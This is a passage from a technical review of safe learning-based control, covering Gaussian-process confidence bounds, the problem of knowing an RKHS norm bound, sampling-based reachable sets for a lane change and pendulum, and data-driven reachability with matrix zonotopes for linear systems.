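The 95% also refers to functions drawn at random from the GP, while the machine has one fixed g. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that in this setting chance enters only through the data, for example through measurement noise. The guarantee therefore has to take the form

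Pr[|g(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βσₙ(z) for all inputs z and all n] ≥ 1 − δ,

where n is the number of measurements so far and the probability is over the noise.

### A norm for functions

No β can achieve this for an arbitrary g, which might have a spike between the measured points. The theorem therefore considers only functions built from the kernel,

g(z) = α₁k(z, c₁) + α₂k(z, c₂) + …,

and limits of such sums. They form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each has a norm, whose square is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs i, j. With the squared-exponential kernel, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2.

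The norm limits how large a function can get, since |g(z)| is at most ‖g‖√k(z, z). It also limits how fast the function can change. If g equals 1 at one point and −1 at another, its norm is at least √(2/(1−k)), where k is the kernel value between the two points. This minimum is 1.42 when the points are three length-scales apart, 2.25 when they are one length-scale apart, and 20 when they are a tenth of a length-scale apart.

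The theorem assumes that g has norm at most B and that the engineer knows B. Koller and colleagues make this assumption, and Prajapat and colleagues still make it in their 2025 paper.

### The multiplier

Koller and colleagues give

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers what the engineer would not know about g even with perfect measurements, and the second covers noise. The information capacity γ is the largest amount of information that n measurements could carry about g. It grows with n, but more slowly than n for many common kernels. Computing γ exactly is NP-hard, but it can be approximated with bounded error.

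With B = 2, λ = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.4 × √25.6 = 2.02 and β is about 4.0. (Prajapat and colleagues write the multiplier as √β, so a multiplier of 4 corresponds to β = 16 in their notation.) The SafeMPC experiments used β = 2, which is less than the noise term alone in this example.

The true gap is larger because the formula fails for small λ. For a bound of nearly the same form, Fiedler and colleagues require the noise variance entered into the GP to be at least 1. Here that variance is λ² = 0.01.

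Suppose, for example, that g is zero everywhere, so that B = 0 is correct. With one measurement, γ is 2.3 and the formula gives β = 1.1. At the measured point, the GP's mean is almost exactly the noise and σ is almost exactly λ. The bound therefore fails whenever the noise exceeds about 1.1 standard deviations in magnitude. For Gaussian noise, this happens 26% of the time instead of 1%.

Fiedler and colleagues also give a version, based on a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, that holds for small variances. If the λ in the GP matches the real noise, it becomes

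β = B + √(ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The controller can compute the determinant from the points it has visited, so it no longer needs γ. Its logarithm is at most 2γ, so β is at most 9.0 in the example. Setting δ = 0.0001 for higher confidence raises this bound only to 9.6, but each unit increase in B adds one unit to β.

A larger β quickly shortens the horizon over which a check can pass. In the single-coordinate example with r⁺ = 1.2r + 0.05, the 0.05 came from βσ, and the check failed at step 5. If β was 2 in that example, the check fails at step 3 with β = 4 and at step 2 with β = 9.

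### One event for the whole life of the machine

The guarantee gives the probability that the band μ ± βσ contains g at every input and after every measurement. The planner can therefore look many steps ahead, compare thousands of plans and add data after each step without lowering this probability. The theorem still holds when the controller chooses its next input based on earlier measurements, as SafeMPC does. The noise in each new measurement must average zero and rarely be large, given everything that has happened before.

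Suppose 1,000 cars each learn their own model with δ = 0.01. On average, at most ten of them will ever have a band that misses g somewhere. For the others, every reachable set computed from the band contains the true state for as long as they drive. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular cars. The theorem gives no guarantee for a car whose band misses g, although a miss does no harm if it is in a region the car never visits.

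Process noise, such as gusts of wind that differ at each step, still needs a separate allowance in the sets.

### What happens when β is too small

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a fixed β = 2 fails. They generated 100 functions with norm 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the resulting band contained the whole function. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands missed part of the function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If that is the spread between functions, it is close to the largest possible for this average, so for many functions the bands must have failed either almost never or almost always.

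According to the paper, the measurements covered only the interval from 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, σ is 1 and the band is ±2, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10. Many of the misses may therefore lie where there were no data, which is where an exploring controller needs the band to be right.

They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a system's best setting while trying only settings it classifies as safe. All runs used the same function, whose true norm was 10.

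| How β was chosen | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01, assumed norm 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01, true norm 10 | 0 |

The failure rate was supposed to be at most 1%, but it was 13% when the wrong norm was used. There were no failures with the right norm, so the formula was conservative for this function.

SafeOpt evaluates a fixed function and has no dynamics, so these rates do not apply to SafeMPC. SafeMPC's ellipsoids also contain padding for other errors, which may make up for a β that is too small, though the theorem does not guarantee this. The padding could be one reason its cart-pole runs never failed with β = 2.

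Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had earlier argued in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) that control engineers should compute β from the data instead of guessing it. With 50 measurements and a noise level of 0.5, their values of β ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 4.9 for δ = 0.0001, and the band contained the true function in every run. But their formula lacks a factor that matters when the GP's noise variance is below 1, as the single-measurement example shows, so these values are proven valid only if the GP used a noise variance of at least 1.

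They also applied their bound to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. The data narrowed the range of possible forces enough that a nine-step model predictive controller kept much more of its allowed region than it did with the original range of ±7. Some of this gain came from knowing B, which they knew because they had generated the force themselves. The force's norm of 2, with a kernel of height 4, already limits the force to ±4 without any data.

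### A wrong kernel

Engineers rarely know the length-scale ℓ and usually fit it to the data. The theorem does not cover this, because it takes the kernel as given.

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of an error in the length-scale ℓ. They generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 but set the GP's length-scale to 0.5, which suits smoother functions. Using 10,000 data sets per function, they counted the functions for which the band failed more often than δ allows.

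| δ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that exceeded δ, out of 50 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

At a nominal 99.99%, the guarantee failed for a quarter of the functions. More functions fail at this level because the target becomes a thousand times stricter while β grows only from 3.9 to 4.6. The result also depended on how the functions were generated. No function built as a weighted sum of bumps exceeded δ, so a test on such functions alone would have missed the problem.

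A length-scale that is too short is safer, but it can raise the function's norm, so the 2021 paper's claim that the bound then holds unchanged is not quite right. On the real line, a bump with length-scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel but 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2. For a bump over five variables, the number of state and input entries of the cart-pole, the norm rises to 4.6. An engineer who shortens the length-scale to be safe therefore has to increase B as well.

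The same paper derives a wider band that stays valid if the kernel is off by at most a known amount. It contained every function in every run, but its average width was about 95. If the kernel has height 1, a function with norm 2, like the paper's example, stays between −2 and 2, so a band this wide is useless.

A related mismatch arises when a controller uses a faster approximation of the kernel. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) accounts for this by adding a bound on the approximation error to βσ, but still needs B.

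### Hidden states and changing systems

The theorem allows noise in the observed outcome but treats the recorded state and input as exact. Suppose grip depends on tyre temperature, which the car does not measure. The same z then leads to different outcomes on cold and warm tyres. These differences persist for minutes, so they do not average out the way the theorem assumes noise does.

The theorem also assumes that g never changes. If the road freezes, σ stays small wherever the car collected data on dry asphalt. The reachable sets therefore stay narrow, but they still describe how the car moves with the grip it had on dry asphalt.

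### Can anyone know B?

The main criticism is that measurements can never establish the norm bound. Adding to g a function that is zero at all the measured points leaves the data unchanged but can make the norm arbitrarily large.

Finite data can provide only a lower bound on the norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the standard kernel interpolant has the smallest norm of all functions in the space that pass through the data, so g must have at least that norm.

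Fiedler and colleagues (2024) argue that prior knowledge does not solve this either. For many kernels the norm measures a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but they know of no realistic case where anyone has used engineering knowledge to derive a value for B. Choosing a very large B can leave the algorithm unable to explore, and it is unclear what value would count as very large for a given machine.

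Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on such a bound. SafeMPC's guarantee needs B for the same purpose. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) keeps the assumption but calls finding tighter certified bounds on the norm an open problem.

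**Bounds for limited noise.** One reply is to make a cautious B less costly. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit and compute the tightest possible band. They compared its average width with that of a GP band, here for measurements on a grid and noise of at most 5:

| Assumed B | Tightest band | GP band |
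|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 20.3 | 1,090 |
| 1800 | 22.5 | 1,624 |
| 2400 | 24.4 | 2,158 |

Doubling B nearly doubles the width of the GP band but widens the tightest band by only 20%. At a measured point, the noise limit alone confines g to an interval of width 10, whatever B is. This weakens the argument that a cautious B makes the band useless, at least where data are dense. But the engineer still has to choose a valid B, and the tightest band also requires a noise limit. Doubling the assumed noise limit widens that band from 20.3 to 36.4.

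*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends tight bounds of this kind to functions with several outputs. Its bound has the same structure as a GP confidence bound, which makes it easier to use in existing planners.

**Estimating the norm.** Wenzel and colleagues track how the interpolant's norm grows as they add measurements and extrapolate to its limit. For sin(2πx) and one of their kernels, the true norm is 64.69 and their estimated upper bound is 65.03. They write that the bound held in all their tests, but for the same function with a rougher kernel, their table lists a bound of 4.49873 and a true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is tiny, but it confirms their caveat that applying the theory to finitely many points is partly heuristic.

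The method needs noise-free measurements from everywhere in the region, so it suits replacing a known controller with a faster approximation, but not learning unknown dynamics, where the controller needs B before it can collect such data safely. The tests used up to 81 × 81 points for functions of two variables. The same density over the cart-pole's five variables would take about 3.5 billion points.

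*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimate the norm while the algorithm runs. The later paper proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Wenzel and colleagues object that both papers treat the unknown function as random.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche avoid the norm in their 2019 paper on uniform error bounds. They instead assume that g is random and derive probable limits on its slope, as Fiedler and colleagues describe it. This assumption is not a weaker form of the norm assumption, because for the usual kernels a function drawn from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one, so no B would be valid for it.

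The probability also means something different here because it is an average over the machines that are plausible under the GP prior. This can be useful for a manufacturer whose products vary as the prior describes, but the probability can be high even if the bound nearly always fails for one particular machine.

**Using physics.** In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues suggested that domain knowledge might provide B, since the kernel already reflects such knowledge. This works when the unknown part has a known form. Suppose the pendulum's model error g is θ₁ sin(angle) + θ₂ × (angular velocity), with unknown θ₁ and θ₂. An engineer can choose the kernel whose functions are these combinations, and the norm of g is then √(θ₁² + θ₂²). Limits on the mass and the friction coefficient bound θ₁ and θ₂, which gives a value for B. However, such a model leaves out every other effect. If the bearing sticks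 before it starts to turn, g is no longer in the kernel's function space and the guarantee does not apply.

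## A lane change where ellipsoids fail and sampled models succeed

A better shape than the ellipsoid would remove some of SafeMPC's padding, but propagating sets of any shape one step at a time is still conservative, because it lets the unknown dynamics, which are fixed, differ from step to step. In their 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues avoid most of this error by drawing complete models from the GP and simulating each one over the whole horizon. They compared this approach with SafeMPC's ellipsoids on a simulated car changing lanes.

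### A fixed number that the sets treat as changing

Consider a system with a single unknown number θ:

x⁺ = x + θu.

θ is fixed and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The state starts at 0, the inputs are +1, −1, +1 and so on, and the limit is x ≤ 1.5. The first input moves the state to θ, the second moves it back to exactly 0, and then the cycle repeats. The state therefore never exceeds 1.1.

A step-by-step computation passes only the set of states from one step to the next. After the first step, this set is the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. The second step subtracts any possible θ from any state in the interval, which gives −0.2 to 0.2. To reach 0.2, θ would have to be 1.1 in the first step and 0.9 in the second. Every further step widens the interval by 0.1 on each side.

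| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest state the system can reach | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Upper end of the propagated interval | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Upper end with five candidate values of θ | 1.125 | 0.05 | 1.175 | 0.1 | 1.225 | 0.15 | 1.275 |

The interval touches the limit at step 5 and exceeds it at step 7, so the check rejects a plan that is safe for every possible θ. Using a different shape would not help, because the interval is already the exact reachable set when θ may change at every step.

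One fix is to track θ together with x. After the first step, every possible pair has x = θ, and after the second, every pair has x = 0, so uncertainty about x doesn't accumulate. But a GP describes an unknown function, which would take infinitely many numbers to track.

The last row of the table uses a method that also works for functions. It simulates five candidates, θ = 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. Whatever the true value is, one candidate lies within 0.025 of it, so an allowance of 0.025 per step around each path covers the true state. This allowance still accumulates, and the check would fail at step 17. With 41 evenly spaced candidates, it would pass until step 161.

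Feedback also slows the growth, as the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes for GP-based controllers. If the controller adjusts each input by subtracting half the deviation from the plan, the upper end of the propagated interval always stays below 1.23, but the interval still allows for changes in θ that never happen.

### Drawing a whole model

A function has infinitely many values, so a computer can't draw all of them from a GP. It can draw just the ones a simulation needs, one at a time. At the first state and input, it draws a value of g using the GP's mean and standard deviation there, then uses that value to compute the next state. It also adds the value to that model's data, as if it were a noise-free measurement, and draws the next value from the updated GP.

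Each simulated path uses one fixed function for g, so if the simulated car returns to a state and input it has already visited, it gets the same value of g as before, and at nearby points it gets similar values. This restores the dependence between steps that the ellipsoids lose.

Prajapat and colleagues already used such samples in 2024. For the pendulum on which SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially, the convex hulls of 20 sampled paths came close to the spread of 200,000 paths. But such hulls are under-approximations, so a hull that stays within the limits doesn't prove that the true system will. The 2024 paper showed only that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, some sample comes arbitrarily close to the true function at any finite set of points. The 2025 paper gives a sufficient number of samples.

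### How many models are enough

The aim is to have at least one sampled model that lies within a tolerance ε of the true g at every point. Suppose a single model does so with probability p. All N independent models miss with probability (1−p)^N, and this is at most δ/2 if

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1−p).

For δ = 0.01 and p = 1%, N has to be at least 528.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that p is at least e^−(C+φ(ε)), which gives the bound

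N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^−(C+φ(ε))).

The small-ball exponent φ(ε) measures how rarely a function drawn from the zero-mean GP stays between −ε and ε everywhere, which happens with probability e^−φ(ε). The other term in the exponent, C, reflects how far the true function is from the GP's mean.

To see why φ can be large, suppose a function behaves like ten independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each value lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 8%, but all ten do with probability 10⁻¹¹, so φ is 25.3. If data reduce each standard deviation to 0.1, the probability for all ten rises to 2.2% and φ falls to 3.8. With C = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound on N then falls from almost four trillion to about 1,800.

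C comes from a lemma by van der Vaart and van Zanten. For a single standard Gaussian variable, the probability of landing within ε of a number h is at least e^(−h²/2) times the probability of landing within ε of zero. The lemma extends this bound to functions, with the norm of h replacing its absolute value. The 2025 paper omits the square when stating the lemma, but its proof uses the squared norm. Here h is the difference between g and the GP's mean, and C is an upper bound on half its squared norm.

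Before any measurement, the mean is zero and C is B²/2, where B is the assumed bound on the norm of g. The required number of models, N, is therefore very sensitive to B. Raising B from 2 to 4 adds 6 to C and multiplies N by about 400, but adds only 2 to the multiplier β of a confidence band. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 less than doubles N.

The formula uses δ/2 because the other half of δ covers the chance that measurement noise puts g outside the GP's confidence band, which would make C false. If the noise has a known limit, C always holds, and log δ replaces log(δ/2). The probability then refers only to the computer's random draws.

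Both of the paper's experiments use this second version, which can require far fewer models. When the noise has no known limit, the formula for C contains a term that grows with the amount of data. If the band's multiplier is 4, a precise measurement far from all the others adds about 8 to C, which multiplies N by almost 3,000. Twenty such measurements would require more than 10⁶⁹ models. Precise measurements normally bring the sampled models closer to the truth, so this increase comes from a loose bound. The version for limited noise avoids the increase if the limit is small compared with the noise level λ that the GP uses.

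N also grows very fast as the tolerance ε shrinks. With a squared-exponential kernel, φ(ε) is at most a constant times (log(1/ε))^(1+d), where d is the number of inputs of the unknown function. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 doubles the logarithm, so this upper bound grows by a factor of 8 for two inputs and 64 for five. If φ itself rose from 2 to 16, N would grow by a factor of about 1.2 million. For Matérn kernels, which describe rougher functions, the bound grows faster, like (1/ε)^(d/ν), where ν measures smoothness.

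The region where the functions have to agree must also be bounded, although the paper's definition covers the whole space. Over an unbounded region, a function drawn with a squared-exponential kernel leaves every band somewhere, so p would be zero.

Scenario optimisation, an older way of planning with sampled models, assumes that the true system is itself a draw from the distribution that supplies the samples. Prajapat and colleagues need no such assumption, because their theorem treats g as fixed and relies on the norm bound instead. (Methods that sample whole trajectories of the real system raise different questions.)

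### A ball around every path

The true path can still drift away from the path of the closest model, for two reasons. The model is wrong by up to ε at each step, and process noise of up to w̄ disturbs the real system. The dynamics can then stretch the resulting gap. If they multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step, the gap after k steps is at most

r(k) = (ε + w̄)(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)).

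If model error and noise enter the state through a scaling factor, as they do for the car, r grows by the same factor. Nobody knows which model is the close one, so the method places a ball of radius r(k) around the state of every model. The union of the balls contains the true state at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and this guarantee holds for every sequence of inputs.

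A linear limit a·x ≤ b is easy to check with these sets, because the largest value of a·x over the union is its largest value among the N simulated states plus r(k) times the length of a.

The final radius of the balls depends heavily on L. Over 51 steps, the sum 1 + L + … + L⁵⁰ is about 53 for L = 1.0016 and about 54,600 for L = 1.2. With ε = 0.001 and no noise, the radius would be 0.053 in the first case and 55 in the second. More samples reduce ε but not w̄, which the method still propagates step by step under worst-case assumptions.

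Worst-case treatment suits noise better than it suits g, because noise really can differ from step to step. Still, if gusts of wind could move a car by 1 cm per step, worst-case treatment would add about half a metre to the radius after 51 steps, even with L = 1.0016 and however many models were used.

### Discarding models to keep a plan available

Prajapat and colleagues prove recursive feasibility, which Koller and colleagues left unproven for SafeMPC. This means that if the first search succeeds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a passing plan exists at every later time. The proof requires the controller to discard models that turn out to be wrong.

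Suppose a plan passes at time k. The controller applies its first input and measures the new state. It then simulates every model again, starting from the measured state and using the remaining inputs of the old plan. If a model is within ε of the truth, its new path can differ from its old one by at most

cᵢ = Lⁱ(ε + w̄) + 2ε(1 + L + … + L^(i−1))

after i more steps. The first term is the error of the one-step prediction, stretched by the dynamics. The second covers the model's own error, which counts twice because it affects both paths.

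A model whose paths differ by more than this can't be within ε of the truth, so the controller deletes it. Without this rule, a wrong model's path could jump when the simulation restarts from the measured state. It might then cross a limit that the real system would never reach, and the planner would find no plan that keeps every model within the limits.

The planner keeps each path away from the limits by a margin that grows by cᵢ from one step of the horizon to the next. When time advances by one step, the paths of the remaining models shift by at most cᵢ, so the rest of the old plan still keeps the required margins. The planner completes the plan with a fixed input that keeps all the sampled models in the terminal safe set.

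These deletions never remove the model close to the truth. If the controller deletes its last model, either the original draw contained no such model or one of the assumptions was false.

These margins can be much larger than the balls. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and no noise, the balls have a radius of 0.1 after ten steps, while the margin is 1.0 because it grows with the square of the number of steps. If every sampled model also stretches distances by at most L, the second term of cᵢ disappears and the margin falls to 0.1.

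The terminal set only has to work for the sampled models, which an engineer can examine. This is an advantage over SafeMPC's experiments, where Koller and colleagues used the true dynamics for the terminal set. The same theory shows that the system settles near its target, within a distance that shrinks as ε and w̄ shrink.

### The lane change

The car's state is its two-dimensional position, heading and speed, and its inputs are the steering angle and acceleration. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the speed follows a known equation. The unknown part of the dynamics, which describes how position and heading change, depends only on the heading and steering angle. They trained the GP on 45 noise-free measurements from a five-by-nine grid.

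The manoeuvre is an evasive lane change similar to a standard ISO test. It lasts 51 steps of 60 ms, about three seconds. The track boundaries are parallel straight lines, so they are linear constraints. Prajapat and colleagues optimised the inputs using the true dynamics, so the plan was safe by construction, and the comparison shows which method can verify this. It does not show that a planner using only the GP would have found the manoeuvre.

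The lane-change experiment used δ = 0.01 and w̄ = 10⁻⁶, with reachable sets computed from 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled models. For a given number of models N, the sample bound can be solved for the smallest tolerance ε it allows. With 200 models, each must have about a 1 in 44 chance of being close enough, whereas with 20 million a 1 in 4.3 million chance is enough, so ε can be much smaller. The reachable sets became tighter as N increased, and with enough models they stayed inside the track for the whole manoeuvre. Beyond a certain N, though, more samples barely reduced ε.

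SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially for the same inputs. They were extremely conservative within 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and became too large to compute after that.

Prajapat and colleagues blame two things for this, the lost dependence between steps and the repeated enclosure in ellipsoids. Their comparison does not separate the two, and the methods also differ in how they measure distance. For their own balls, they used a norm that weights the entries of the state, and they chose the weights together with a linear feedback so that distances grow as little as possible, which gave L = 1.0016. Propagating the GP's full uncertainty step by step with the same L would give a radius after 14 steps of about 14 times the largest one-step uncertainty. That may well be too large for the track, but it is not exponential growth. Much of SafeMPC's failure on the car therefore seems to come from coarse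 bounds on how the dynamics stretch distances. A better norm and feedback could tighten these bounds without sampling.

The value of L is questionable because the theorem requires a bound for the true car, but the norm and the feedback came from the slopes of the sampled models.

The 99% guarantee is also an estimate, because Prajapat and colleagues found φ(ε) by sampling rather than deriving it from the kernel. They drew functions from the GP and counted how many stayed within ε of its mean. For a probability such as 1 in 4 million, even millions of draws produce only a few such functions, and a computer can compare each function with the mean only at finitely many points.

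Two properties of the example also keep the numbers low. The noise bound is only 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a disturbance of a hundredth of a millimetre per step at 10 m/s. The unknown function has two inputs instead of the three in the 2024 car model, because speed has moved into the known part. This reduces the exponent of log(1/ε) in the bound on φ from four to three.

### The pendulum and the clock

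Prajapat and colleagues tested the full controller, which replans and deletes models, on a simulated pendulum 10 m long. The unknown function again has two inputs, the angle and the acceleration that the controller applies, and the GP learned it from 36 measurements. The pendulum starts about 57 degrees from upright and has to come to rest upright without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity.

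With ε = 0.002, δ = 0.001 and w̄ = 0.0001, the bound required only 70 models. In the run the paper shows, the controller brought the pendulum upright and stayed within every limit. Its feedback and norm gave L = 0.96, so differences between states shrink, and the radius of the balls can never exceed 25 times the single-step error.

Seventy sampled models are surprisingly few, and they are enough only if each has at least a 9% chance of being close to the truth, which means that C + φ(ε) is at most 2.4. B² can then exceed the squared norm of the GP's mean by at most about 5. In a simulation one can compute the norm of the true function and choose B accordingly. For a real machine, a cautious engineer would choose a larger B and might need thousands of times as many models.

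Computing time is the more immediate obstacle. The planner iteratively improves a single sequence of inputs that has to work for all the models. Each iteration took 104.6 ms on average, on a server processor with a powerful graphics card. The pendulum needs a new input every 15 ms, so the controller is about seven times too slow. The controller also runs only one iteration per time step, which may not find a plan that satisfies all the constraints, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists. Falling back on the rest of the old plan would solve this problem.

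The 2024 version came closer to real time because it used fewer models. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with steps of 60 ms and a horizon of 16 steps, Prajapat and colleagues measured these times:

| Sampled models | One iteration | Two iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 ms | 43 ms |
| 20 | 32 ms | 64 ms |
| 40 | 51 ms | 100 ms |
| 80 | 111 ms | 235 ms |

The overtaking run used 20 models and two iterations, so on average its computation slightly exceeded the available time. The car passed the other vehicles without a collision, but no finite-sample guarantee covered this result. Under the later bound, 20 models give 99% confidence only if each one is close enough with a probability of at least 23%. The 2024 controller also discarded older sampled values to shorten the computation, so a sampled function could change from one time step to the next, whereas the later proof requires the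 same functions throughout. The 2024 planner was not recursively feasible either, and its safety theorem covered only a plan that satisfies the constraints for every function in the GP's band, which no finite sample can establish.

### What followed

The 2025 controller draws its models once, from data collected beforehand, and uses later measurements only to delete some of them. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) add learning while the controller runs in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their controller plans trajectories that are safe under every model in the GP's band and that reach an informative state under at least one of them. If the real system follows that model's prediction, the controller gets the measurement it planned for, and if not, the deviation itself is informative. They prove that the controller learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance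 in finite time without resets. Their implementation for car racing and drone flight again uses sampled models.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the sample bound to train a control policy safely. They draw the models before seeing any data, so C is B²/2 for each entry of the state. As the GP improves, they clip every model to its confidence band. This avoids the terms that grow with the data, but the exponents of all the entries add up. With four entries, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 13,000 models before φ is included.

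Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large but report that far fewer models were enough in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole, their method stayed within its safety limit in every training episode, while a version that used only the GP's mean did not. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car, but they replaced the GP with a group of neural networks, to which the bound does not apply. Their safety constraint is also weaker because it limits only the expected total cost of a run, so an individual run may exceed the limit even when the average does not.

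Other researchers have kept step-by-step propagation and tried to improve it. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) combines it with a GP that the controller updates during operation. This approach is attractive because it can give strong guarantees with efficient computation, whereas the sampling controller has to simulate and constrain every model it draws.

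## A linear system known only from noisy measurements

SafeMPC and the sampling controller had to learn an unknown function. If an engineer knows that the system is linear, only the entries of two matrices are unknown, and the computation needs neither a kernel nor a bound on a function's norm. The next state is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where A and B are the unknown matrices and w is process noise that stays within a known zonotope. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, compute reachable sets for such systems directly from recorded states and inputs. Instead of picking the single best model, they enclose every pair of matrices that could have produced the data and propagate the states through all of them.

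### Every matrix that fits the data

Suppose there are T recorded transitions. Let the columns of a matrix D be the states and inputs before each transition, the columns of X₊ the states after it, and the columns of W the unknown noise. Then X₊ = [A B]D + W, and if D has a right inverse D†,

[A B] = (X₊ − W)D†.

D† exists if enough of the recorded state-input pairs are linearly independent. With five state variables and one input, D needs six linearly independent columns.

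W is the only unknown on the right-hand side. As W ranges over all values the noise bound allows, the right-hand side ranges over a matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. Each noise generator contributes one generator matrix per recorded transition. The set contains the true A and B because the true noise is one of the allowed values of W.

To get the next reachable set, we multiply the matrix zonotope by the zonotope of current states and inputs. If the first has centre C and generators Gᵢ, and the second has centre c and generators gⱼ, the product has centre Cc and three kinds of generators:

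- Cgⱼ is the old uncertainty about the state and input, mapped by the central matrix.
- Gᵢc is the effect of the uncertain matrices at the centre of the set.
- Gᵢgⱼ is the joint effect of both uncertainties.

Finally, we add the generators of the new noise.

This multiplication over-approximates slightly, although Alanwar and colleagues call it exact. The true multiplier of Gᵢgⱼ is the product of two other multipliers, but in the zonotope it varies independently. If a and x both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, ax lies between 0.81 and 1.21, but the zonotope extends from 0.79 to 1.21. Their theorem still holds because the larger set contains the true one. The method also allows different matrices at every step, so it loses the dependence between steps, as the propagated sets did in the lane change.

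### One step with a single state

Take x⁺ = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.05 and two recorded transitions, from 1 to 0.83 and from 2 to 1.58. Here D = (1, 2) and D† is the column (0.2, 0.4), so

a = 0.2(0.83 − w₁) + 0.4(1.58 − w₂) = 0.798 − 0.2w₁ − 0.4w₂.

The matrix zonotope is therefore the interval 0.798 ± 0.03.

This interval contains values that don't fit the data. The first transition requires a to lie between 0.78 and 0.88, and the second requires it to lie between 0.765 and 0.815, so only values from 0.78 to 0.815 fit both. The formula includes the other values because it lets w₁ and w₂ vary independently, although a must be the same in both transitions. Alanwar and colleagues add this condition as linear equations on the multipliers, which gives a constrained matrix zonotope.

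If the current state is between 0.9 and 1.1, the matrix zonotope gives a next set with centre 0.798 and generators 0.0798, 0.03, 0.003 and 0.05, which add up to 0.1628.

| What we know about a | Range of a | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.8 | 0.670 to 0.930 |
| Values that fit both transitions | 0.780 to 0.815 | 0.648 to 0.947 |
| Matrix zonotope | 0.768 to 0.828 | 0.635 to 0.961 |

With a limit of x ≤ 0.95, the matrix zonotope fails the check and the other two pass.

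More data does not always shrink the matrix zonotope. In the scalar case, its half-width is the noise bound times the sum of the |xᵢ|, divided by the sum of the xᵢ². A hundred transitions that all start from x = 1 therefore give the same width as one. Adding data can even widen it. For example, the second transition alone gives ±0.025, but both together give ±0.03. Recording transitions from larger states does help, because the noise is then smaller relative to the state. The set of values that fit all the data, however, never grows, because each transition can only rule values out.

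### The five-state system

The main example of Alanwar and colleagues is a simulated system with five states, one input and a time step of 0.05 s. Each state starts within 0.1 of 1, the input stays within 0.25 of 10, and the noise is at most 0.005. The data are three trajectories of ten transitions each.

With the true matrices, the first state lies within 0.128 of its centre after one step. The starting set accounts for 0.112 of this, the input for 0.011 and the noise for 0.005. Alanwar and colleagues compared the sets computed from the true matrices with three versions computed from data. The table lists the methods by the size of their sets, smallest first.

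| Method | Computing time |
|---|---|
| True matrices | 7 ms |
| Constrained matrix zonotope with side information | 20 s |
| Constrained matrix zonotope | 12 s |
| Matrix zonotope | 8 ms |

The sets computed by all three data-driven versions contained the true reachable sets at every step. The sets are compared only in plots, without numerical sizes. The side information was that certain entries of A are at most 0.001 in magnitude, because some states do not influence each other. An engineer might know this from the physics of the machine. The constrained versions give tighter sets but take more than a thousand times as long, which makes them too slow for a controller that must repeat the whole calculation every 0.05 s.

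They also fitted a single model with N4SID, a standard identification method, and allowed for two standard deviations of uncertainty in the model. The resulting sets were much larger than those from the matrix zonotope, even though allowing for two standard deviations does not provide a guarantee.

The example is favourable in that its noise zonotope has only one generator, so the noise shifts all five states by the same amount. Independent noise in each state would require five generators and five times as many generator matrices.

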